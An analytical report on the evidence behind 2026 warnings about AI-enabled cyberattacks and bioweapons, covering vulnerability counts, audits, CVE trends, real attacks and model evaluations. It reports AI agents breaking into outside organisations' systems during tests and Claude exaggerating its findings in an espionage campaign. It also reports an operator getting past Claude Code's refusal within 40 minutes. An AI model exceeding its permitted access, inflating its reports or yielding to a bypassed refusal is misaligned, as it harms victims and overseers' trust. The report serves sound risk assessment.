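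However, "thousands" could be accurate even if the unreviewed findings held up much less often than the reviewed ones. Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 severe flaws, so Anthropic needed another 906 to reach 2,000. That is about 20 percent of the unreviewed findings, and 62 percent of the reviewed ones had held up. By late May, outside reviewers had largely checked the count behind "more than a thousand", and "thousands" was a reasonable estimate. The figures don't show how many of these flaws Anthropic had found by 7 April, when it first made the claim.

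Some of the flaws were clearly important. In wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and built a working exploit. An attacker could have used it to host a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The developers have fixed the flaw.

#### Few repairs

By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, and knew of patches for 75. It had sent 175 of the 530 without outside review, so their severity ratings were the model's own.

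Schneier found the shortage of patches suspicious. Anthropic gave three reasons for it. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed their patches. And maintainers, many of them volunteers, had more reports than they could handle. Several told Anthropic so, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

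Anthropic also reported that companies had used its public Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. No outside party has checked that figure, but it makes sense that a company can fix its own software faster than a volunteer can deal with a stranger's report.

### VulnCheck's audit

Along with the May figures, Anthropic launched a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it had reported or planned to report. Each entry starts as a cryptographic hash and gains details as the flaw moves towards publication. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits if customers distrust other people's severity ratings, and Garrity's articles end with a pitch for that data. But anyone can repeat his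 counts, because the ledger is public.

His first audit, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026), found only 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, which Anthropic had not updated since launching it nearly three weeks earlier. Ten entries were already past the 90-day deadline, but Anthropic had not published their details. It did not update the ledger until late August.

Garrity (2026) then counted again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By September Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, and the ledger listed 2,736 of them. Maintainers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Because withdrawals outnumbered fixes, Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of the findings it had checked were true positives.

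Whether the withdrawals look alarming depends on the total they are compared with.

| Compared with | Withdrawn |
|---|---|
| All 26,153 findings | 0.9% |
| The 2,736 entries in the ledger | 9% |
| The 449 entries fixed, withdrawn or marked as duplicates | 55% |

The smallest percentage means very little because Anthropic had not yet reviewed most of the 26,153 findings, so it had no reason to withdraw them. The largest is misleading because withdrawals will be over-represented among the cases settled early. Anthropic can withdraw an entry as soon as it notices a mistake, but a fix has to wait for a busy maintainer. Nine percent is the fairest of the three, though it could rise because 2,096 reported flaws were still waiting for a fix.

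A withdrawn entry can still describe a real flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known, or if someone edits the details, which gives the entry a new hash. After an edit, the same flaw stays in the ledger under another entry. Garrity's comparison therefore can't show that the true-positive rate is wrong.

The rate is also less impressive than it sounds because Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, along with flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code. Garrity found 18 real flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so those reports didn't improve security.

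#### Who decides what is severe

Garrity's strongest evidence is that, among findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. He couldn't work out the cause of the gap, because Anthropic doesn't publish the component scores behind its ratings. Anthropic (2026) says maintainers often apply project-specific rules, which the model doesn't have when it rates a finding.

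Maintainers know how people use their software, so their view deserves a lot of weight, though they might be inclined to play down flaws in their own work. If they are always right, at most 56 percent of the flaws that Claude rated severe were (51.3 divided by 91.5). In May, the reviewers' results implied that about 5,600 of the 6,202 flaws the model had rated severe were real, and 56 percent of those 5,600 is about 3,150. This is a rough upper estimate based on the minority of flaws for which maintainers had published a rating. Even so, it suggests that the model's inflated ratings are a better reason to doubt any particular rating than to doubt that there were thousands of severe flaws.

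Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed only 202. Anthropic waits before revealing the details of a patched flaw, which may explain some of the difference. Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully enough.

### The November update

Anthropic's later corrections partly support his claim. Its totals for flaws reported to maintainers, and for reports they had acknowledged, were lower in November than in October because the company had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated one another and had stopped counting the duplicates. In September, only two ledger entries were marked as duplicates.

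Other people keep copies of such figures, which helps. The day after the ledger appeared, Coopersmith (2026) posted the headline numbers to a public security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. He is an engineer at Oracle, a Glasswing partner, but has no personal role in the programme.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
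| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent. That share is still low more than five months later, so the 90-day window can't have been the main reason for the shortage of patches. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports. They may lack the time to fix the flaws, as Anthropic believes, or they may not consider them urgent. The totals don't show which explanation is right, and both are probably true of some projects.

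Anthropic is also finding flaws faster than it can report them. The number of unreported candidates rose from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that outside contractors were validating every report before Anthropic sent it. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, to get them out sooner and, in some cases, because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these reports may include false positives.

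For findings that did go to the outside firms, the true-positive rate was 94.2 percent, based on 6,376 reviews. The rate stayed high as reviewers worked through many more findings, so the early ones are less likely to have been unusually good. But the November findings also include flaws found by other Claude models, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

The dashboard also compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms agreed that 1,373 of those were severe. That is 96 percent, compared with 62.4 percent in May. The model may have improved, but the comparison covers only findings that entered the ledger after reviewers had removed false positives, and Anthropic prioritises the most severe flaws for reporting. Applying the 96 percent rate to the whole backlog would repeat April's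 mistake with a larger sample. Even in this favourable group, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and downgraded most of the others to high.

### What the partners found

The open-source figures leave out flaws that the Glasswing partners found in their own software. Anthropic says about 50 partners found more than 10,000 such flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. It hasn't published a breakdown of this total or the results of any outside review.

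The few individual reports are consistent with that average. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic says Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

Mozilla's result is the easiest to check. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in Firefox 150 that it credited Mythos Preview with finding. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* reports that 180 were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla has good reason to rate severity accurately, because its own engineers have to decide which bugs are urgent and fix them.

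The same report credits much of the success to the software around the model. Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. Its newer system lets a model run the code and test whether a suspected bug actually occurs, which eliminates many mistakes before a person sees them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that other AI models also helped. Opus 4.6 had found 22 security bugs for Firefox 148, about a twelfth as many as Mythos Preview, but the comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution unless Mozilla gave both models the same system and the same amount of computing. Mozilla also said it hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

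#### One flaw in curl

The most discouraging result came from curl, a data transfer program built into a huge number of products. Mythos Preview produced five findings. Garrity reports that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, and his colleagues judged three to be false positives, one an ordinary bug, and one a vulnerability. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes the vulnerability as low-severity. In a comment quoted by Epoch AI, he said he saw no evidence that the model had found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

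Many people replied that curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, so there may have been little left to find. Five reports are also too small a sample to draw strong conclusions about a rate based on thousands of reviews. But the result suggests that the rate varies a lot between projects, and that Anthropic's average may be a poor guide for maintainers whose code has already been checked this thoroughly.

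Stenberg has since described another batch of 45 reports on curl. He and his colleagues confirmed five as vulnerabilities, or 11 percent, and considered 36 to be just bugs. He noted that 11 percent was below the average for the vulnerability reports curl received in 2026. The model's record on curl, one in five, is therefore not as bad as it looks.

### The rise in published flaws

More severe flaws are appearing in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs, as expected if AI models are finding them in large numbers. Epoch counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major software and hardware organisations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later reported about 1,550 for June and 2,500 for July. The highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement was about 490.

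Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also gives monthly totals for every organisation that publishes CVEs.

| Month | High- and critical-severity CVEs |
|---|---|
| Monthly average, 2025 | 1,634 |
| February 2026 | 1,905 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 |
| July 2026 | 5,422 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 |

This is a huge increase, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to Mythos Preview. The total rose sharply in March, before the announcement, and then fell in April. *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* (Poleg, 2026) also shows a rise among twenty large companies that was already under way in February. Anthropic and others were using the model before the announcement, which might explain part of the March increase. The steepest rise came in summer and autumn, when other capable models were also available.

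More searching would also produce more findings even if the models had not improved. The Glasswing partners had free usage, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. Epoch therefore treats the increase as weak evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws than its predecessors.

Changes in reporting can also raise the total. Gamblin, who works on forecasts for FIRST, an international association of security response teams, found in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) that organisations published 46 percent more CVEs from January to April than forecasters had expected. He attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had dramatically scaled up. By July, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), he and a colleague attributed the rise to both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. They expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year.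 Organisations passed that number in September, and by 21 November Epoch had counted about 101,000.

Anthropic's open-source search directly accounts for very little of this. By early November its findings had received 230 CVEs, while organisations published about 74,000 in total from April to October. The partners' discoveries must have added more, but nobody can tell how many from the catalogue, partly because some organisations don't publish one CVE per bug. Mozilla, for instance, combines many of the bugs it finds internally into a single entry.

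## Whether the capability has turned into attacks

The last three steps of a cyber warning (uplift, use and harm) depend on what attackers do, which they rarely disclose. The public learns about attacks from security firms, police and government agencies, which detect only some of them, often months later.

### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

VulnCheck, whose researcher Patrick Garrity audited Anthropic's ledger, also keeps a list of catalogued flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 additions to the list from January to June, 10 percent more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVEs, or publicly catalogued flaws, rose by 45 percent over the same period, so attackers were using only slightly more flaws even though many more were becoming public.

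| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New exploited flaws per 100 new CVEs | 2.7 (peak, second half of 2023) | 1.4 |
| Share exploited on or before the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025 figure) | About 200 |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

Only the last row suggests that attackers got faster. The number of flaws they used within a month hardly changed, so the drop in the median seems to come from flaws that had been public for longer. The drop may not reflect new skill, because if the catalogue suddenly contains many more recent flaws, the ones attackers pick will be younger on average even if attackers work no faster.

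Garrity combined his record of Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative to find out whether flaws discovered with AI are especially dangerous. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the overall rate for the half-year. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. Anthropic's findings had led to 126 CVEs by then, and attackers had used one. Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped so far and that its impact was "real but modest".

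*H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), by Recorded Future, another firm that sells information about threats, lists 215 exploited flaws for the same six months, 34 percent more than in the first half of 2025. The other firm's total is more than twice as large, so the trend within each list is more informative than either total. A quarter of the flaws on Recorded Future's list became public before 2025, including 17 in 2020 or earlier. That fits the sceptics' point that attackers already have plenty of old flaws to use.

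### What the figures leave out

The 1.3 percent rate covers flaws that researchers found and reported, usually so that someone could fix them. A flaw that a criminal finds with AI and keeps secret gets onto the list only if an investigator detects the attack and works out how the criminal found the flaw.

At least one such case has come to light. In May 2026, Google said it had high confidence that criminals had used AI to help discover a zero-day and turn it into an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. The flaw let them get around two-factor authentication in a widely used open-source tool. Google worked with the vendor to fix it and disrupted a planned mass attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, called the case "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but one case isn't enough to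 estimate how many others there are.

Evidence of exploitation also arrives late. In Recorded Future's data, the first sign came a median of 31 days after a flaw became public, but the average was 564 days because attackers keep returning to old flaws. So by June, neither list included many of the flaws published in spring 2026 that attackers will eventually use.

The strongest models were also hard for attackers to get. The public had no version of Mythos until 9 June, when one was released with filters. OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was public for only the last part of the period. So the figures mostly reflect what attackers did with older models. They are good evidence that no wave of attacks on AI-discovered flaws had begun by June, but weak evidence against Anthropic's forecast, which was about what would happen once models like Mythos Preview had spread.

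### GTG-1002

The best-known attack with an AI model happened before any of this. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage. According to Axios's summary of the report, AI agents attacked roughly 30 targets worldwide and handled 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on their own. Anthropic acknowledged that only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work.

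Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published any indicators of compromise, the traces that help other defenders recognise an intruder. Without them, outsiders could not confirm Anthropic's account or check their own networks for the same group. Some pointed out that the attackers had mostly used well-known, freely available hacking tools, and doubted that the AI had made them much more dangerous.

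The percentage is hard to interpret too. An operation might involve thousands of routine probes and five important decisions. If people make those decisions and the model runs the probes, the model has done more than 99 percent of the work, yet the operation would fail without the people.

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from a Washington think tank in spring 2026, accepts that the campaign was a significant development but stresses that it was one of the first confirmed cases and probably the work of a state. If Anthropic's account is accurate, GTG-1002 is strong evidence that attackers have used Claude, but much weaker evidence of uplift, because a state group already has skilled people and nobody knows what it would have achieved without Claude.

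### Who gained from AI before the summer

CSIS considers another case more typical. In 2025 and 2026, one capable operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and ChatGPT. The operator directed every stage, but the AI tools sped up the work and helped survey hundreds of servers. Claude Code at first refused to help, but the operator got past the refusal within 40 minutes. This case is better evidence of uplift than GTG-1002 because one person did what would normally take a team, but again there is no comparison with the same person working without AI.

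CSIS cites an assessment by the security firm CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups are likely to gain the most from AI. These groups know enough to notice when a model is wrong, but lack the staff to work as quickly or on as many targets as the best groups. Less skilled criminals often can't spot the mistakes. For example, two kinds of ransomware had the same encryption flaw because both came from templates generated by the same criminal chatbot.

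Some of the statistics are easy to misread. CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. The label describes the attackers, so the figure could rise because more groups had started using AI for something, even if they attacked no more often. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI as on traditional ones. This figure is more useful because it compares results with and without AI, which is necessary to measure uplift. But it concerns deceptive writing, while the warnings about Mythos were about exploits.

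Recorded Future concluded that in the first half of 2026 AI mostly augmented existing methods, and that most of the AI-enabled malware it had observed used a model for limited tasks. One Android program, for instance, used Google's Gemini to interpret what was on the phone's screen so that the malware would be harder to remove. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, declined in its annual report from March to call 2025 the year when breaches became "the direct result of AI", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*.

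### The autumn of 2026

In September, the same part of Google still had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system on real targets. The closest case was a thief who wrote one prompt and a set of instructions, then let AI agents collect thousands of logins in under six hours. In November, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported that Google had found a system that turned new patches into working attacks and launched them "without a human in the loop". The system was on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet, along with data stolen from victims. The operator, who wrote comments in Russian, seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

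Here a criminal had apparently automated the kind of N-day attack that Anthropic's researchers had described in their tests on Firefox and Windows patches. But the targets were ordinary websites, and Google has not published how many attacks succeeded.

AI may have shortened the time defenders had to respond to flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. According to OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026), attackers exploited two flaws in the program in late August, and researchers using AI had working attacks within a day. Four days later, someone used the flaws against hundreds of organisations. Google thinks this attacker probably used AI too. Many organisations take longer than four days to install a patch.

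#### Reports from governments

Several governments reported attacks by AI agents within a few weeks of each other. *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, an advisory from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, announced the first confirmed Swiss cases on 24 November and described them as "a shift in the cyber threat landscape". Two days later the agency's director put the total at five, four of them successful. Three of the targets were operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications. The agents breached two of the three, but The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports no major disruption.

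The same article quotes Britain's NCSC, which had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. Some of these attacks caused downtime on internet-connected services. Italy's incident response team reported that agents had broken into many systems within a few hours.

India's response team reported financial losses and warned that attackers using AI were abusing companies' normal business processes. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes the result as unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. In December, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) covered a break-in at an internet provider, where the attacker reached subscriber records and planted hidden back doors on three servers within 13 minutes.

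These are serious crimes, and an attacker who gets into a power or water company might do much worse next time. But none of the reports describes anything close to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

#### More attacks, or more reports

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of reported cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or probably did. It gives some idea of the trend, and it separates cases where AI carried out part of the attack from cases where it only helped in other ways, such as faking a voice for a fraudulent phone call.

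| Year | Reported incidents | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The list comes with a warning that it counts published reports rather than attacks. After the publicity about Mythos, investigators were probably more likely to look for signs of AI and to mention them. Only 57 of the list's 289 incidents since 2023 have support from two or more independent publishers. Even so, the share of incidents in which AI did attack work rose from 16 percent in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026. More publicity could easily raise the total, but it is less likely to explain all of such a large change in what the AI did. The list classifies 25 of the 289 incidents as attacks that the AI ran on its own.

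#### Old weaknesses

Most of the autumn attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. Britain's NCSC lists passwords left in shared code, badly configured systems, missing authentication and poorly protected connections between programs. It considers the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks new, but not the weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the attack tools Google studied exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities" and leave many traces for defenders to find.

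The sceptics were therefore largely right about the kind of attack to expect, and Anthropic had already moved towards their view in its September threat report. But easy targets are common, and cheap agents can attack many of them at once.

There is some sign that the more sophisticated kind of attack is becoming more common. Google counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with a peak of 22 in August. These figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI, and the August peak may be chance. The AI-written exploits in circulation are also often useless. When two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched in October, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security staff had to check each one.

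#### Evidence of uplift

The FBI has come closest to saying publicly that AI gives unskilled attackers new abilities. Its November alert concerned ARTEX, a free tool that uses language models to automate several stages of a break-in. Attackers had been using it since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes a statement that ARTEX "enables threat actors with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once.

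If that is accurate, it goes beyond CSIS's view in the spring that middling groups gained most. The FBI can see investigations that outsiders can't, but its statement gives no cases of novices who failed without the tool and then succeeded with it. The statement also doesn't separate the language model's contribution from that of the surrounding software, a distinction that mattered a great deal in AISLE's experiments.

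In several cases in 2026, attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts to use the AI models available there, running up charges of as much as $1 million. Underground shops resell such access, including to frontier models, for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens. Criminals evidently find this access useful, though we can't tell from the prices whether they use it to attack software or to write fraudulent emails. The trade also weakens the protection that AI companies get from checking who their customers are.

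### Break-ins during tests

AI companies' own agents also entered real systems in 2026, without any criminal directing them. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

These incidents are better evidence of capability than a result on a cyber range, because the organisations were real and nobody had simplified their networks for a test. Recorded Future regards the Hugging Face case as a demonstration that agents can find a flaw, turn it into an attack and carry it out with little human help. That would be unusually clear proof of the second step of a warning, success on real targets.

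We can learn much less about misuse from these incidents. The companies had supplied the models and computing power and set the agents a hacking task. To get the same result, a criminal would need similar access and would have to get past the safeguards on the public product. Nobody compared what a person could do with and without the agents, so the incidents don't measure uplift. RMF24's *Google alarmuje*, relaying a Politico report, also contrasts the Hugging Face break-in, which did not seem intended to harm anyone in particular, with the automated system that hackers had built to attack chosen victims and that Google found in November.

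The incidents support a separate worry about companies losing control of their own agents. Adding them to a count of criminal attacks would mix up the two dangers.

### When nothing terrible happens

If no catastrophic cyberattack occurs in the year after a warning, critics may say the warning was a false alarm, while the company may say it gave defenders time to prepare. A year without an attack is consistent with both explanations, so it does little to settle the argument.

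Suppose, for illustration, that if the warning is true, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 30 percent without good preparation and 5 percent with it. If the warning is false, the chance is 1 percent either way. With good preparation, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 95 percent if the warning is true and 99 percent if it is false. Someone who initially thought the warning was as likely to be true as false should still give it a 49 percent chance of being true after such a year.

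Even if nobody had prepared, the year without a catastrophe would lower that figure only to about 41 percent. Catastrophes are rare enough that one such year is weak evidence, whether or not the warning helped.

A company still can't take credit for the absence of attacks without showing what defenders did. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox bugs that it credited Mythos Preview with finding, and attackers can't use those against anyone who has updated the browser. But by early November, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source projects. Better defence is a poor explanation for the absence of attacks on the flaws that remain open.

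#### What would separate a true warning from a false one

Unpatched systems are the best place to look for evidence, because the warning can't have protected them. The most informative time will be after someone releases an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview at developing exploits, because no company will be able to restrict it. If the warning was right, break-ins to unpatched systems should then increase within months, and by more than break-ins to patched ones. If attackers have such a model for a year and the gap between the two doesn't grow, Anthropic's forecast was probably wrong, or at least far too early.

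Security firms could measure this. VulnCheck already puts real, vulnerable machines online, which it calls canaries, to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against these machines. A firm that kept the same machines running unchanged for several years could compare attacks before and after each major model release. It would also have to track how many attackers were scanning the internet for other reasons.

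The comparison can't be made yet because the open-weight models tested so far, including Kimi K3, are not good enough at building exploits. If Peter Haigh's forecast is right, good enough ones will be available by the end of 2027.

Failed attacks also help show whether the threat is real. If defences are holding back a real threat, investigators should find interrupted plans, such as the mass attack that Google disrupted in May, and AI companies should be banning accounts that were making real progress on exploits. Both should be rare if there was never much of a threat. The companies hold much of this evidence in their logs and could publish regular counts, using the same definition each year.

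Another clue is how often attackers already know about a flaw when a defender's model finds it. Frequent overlap would mean that attackers and defenders are finding the same flaws at about the same pace, so each week's delay in patching would be risky. Garrity's count of one exploited flaw among 126 suggests little overlap so far, but it can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

### The March prediction

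In March, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately telling US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". A person briefed on the coming models told Axios's chief executive that a large-scale attack could happen that year. Both claims were about what was likely or possible, so the record of attacks can make them more or less credible but can't strictly refute them.

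Large-scale attacks have happened, if the term means attacks on many organisations at once. The PaperCut attacker hit hundreds, and Italy reported mass break-ins within hours, although investigators are not certain about AI's part in the PaperCut case. But by early December, no publicly documented attack had caused damage close to the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Anthropic was right that attacks with AI would become more common in 2026, but no public evidence supports its claim that Mythos Preview in particular would cause the increase. The public reports do not trace any of the autumn attacks to Mythos Preview, and most of the tools they describe are free programs that can run on various models. The attackers may well have used models that were available before April. The August open letter forecast attacks "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. So far, the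 evidence that attacks have become more widespread is much better than the evidence that they have become more sophisticated.

Some of the reassuring claims have held up less well. In the spring, CSIS called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational", but added that this was true only for now. About seven months later, Google had found a working but fairly crude example. Google now expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, which means by May 2027.

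## Whether the biological-weapons warnings are supported

Nobody can responsibly test a biological weapon the way they can test a software exploit on a spare computer, because a successful test would create the danger. Testers have to use harmless stand-ins or ask experts to judge written plans, and a plan that impresses experts may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work.

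Biological findings also stay secret longer than the details of software flaws. Someone who discovers a software flaw can publish the details once it is patched, but a dangerous biological method can't be patched, so a company may never be able to publish the model's answers that alarmed its experts. Outsiders see only a score or a rating and have to trust the people who saw the answers.

There are also few real events to judge the warnings by. Security firms count hundreds of newly exploited software flaws every six months, but biological attacks are so rare that a trend in them could take decades to appear. A year without a biological attack is even weaker evidence against the warnings than a year without a catastrophic cyberattack, because it would be very likely even if the warnings were true.

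### What the companies have claimed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The safeguards included tighter protection against theft of the model and classifiers that block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision, including knowledge tests, uplift trials and probing by experts. Anthropic later explained that, as the scores improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. It released a smaller model, Sonnet 4, under the older standard.

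The new safeguards had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The gap doesn't show how dangerous the models were, but it made the precaution narrower than the announcement suggested.

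OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that several companies added safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

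Part of the reason was that the tests had become too easy. When models did worse than experts, a company could treat a low score as a sign of safety. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, points out that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks can no longer rule out danger. High scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, either.

Anthropic made a stronger claim in June 2026, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and could materially increase an expert team's chance of developing a new biological weapon. It still judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

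Those two statements are compatible partly because, since the May revision, a model crosses the CB-2 threshold only if it can substitute for scarce experts. In April, according to *CB Threat Models*, it only had to "significantly help" threat actors, which is close to how Anthropic described Mythos 5. A finding that a model had not crossed the threshold was therefore less reassuring in June than in April.

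According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's policy also now gives less weight to such yes-or-no verdicts and more to overall estimates of risk. In June, Anthropic estimated the risk for novel weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model".

On 1 September, Anthropic's wording about known weapons became firmer. It had *treated* Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic technical training, but it *judged* that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, had reached it. It held "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

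| Date | Model | Company's position | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Might help people with basic training | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Could not rule it out |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Treated as able to help people with basic training | Could not rule it out |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Can significantly help well-resourced attackers | Inference from exercises on paper |
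| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Able to help people with basic training | Company's judgement |

None of these demonstrates a capability the way a working software exploit does. By June, Anthropic had also shifted the burden of proof, writing that, given the other evidence, it would put Mythos 5 at CB-1 by default unless it saw compelling evidence to the contrary. Another CB-1 designation made under that default provides little new information.

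In the same month, however, Anthropic rated its less capable Sonnet 5 as giving limited extra help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. A company that wanted all its products to sound dangerous would have less reason to distinguish between them in this way.

### How the companies test

Knowledge tests are the easiest kind of evidence to gather. Testers ask a model difficult questions and compare its score with those of experts. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR. Mythos 5 scored 56 percent on a virology test that includes images, while experts averaged 22 percent.

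These tests don't measure how well a novice could use the model. Experts write the questions, using the right terms and including the details that matter. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biosecurity problems that they solved on a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scale Labs, which ran the study with academic partners, reports that the novices with AI models also beat trained experts on several of the benchmarks. The study shows real uplift in answering questions, which is only part of what an attacker would have to do.

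Scores can also understate a model's ability. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both Mythos Preview's 0.81 and the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. Anthropic says the newer model is probably no less capable and scored lower because it gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn marks. This explanation is plausible, but it shows that scores leave much room for interpretation even when a company sets the threshold in advance.

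#### Experts probing the model

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate the help they get. They can explore far more of the work than a fixed set of questions covers, but their ratings are opinions, and some experts rated scenarios they had helped the model produce. The model's contribution is also hard to separate from the expert's. In chemistry, for example, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5.

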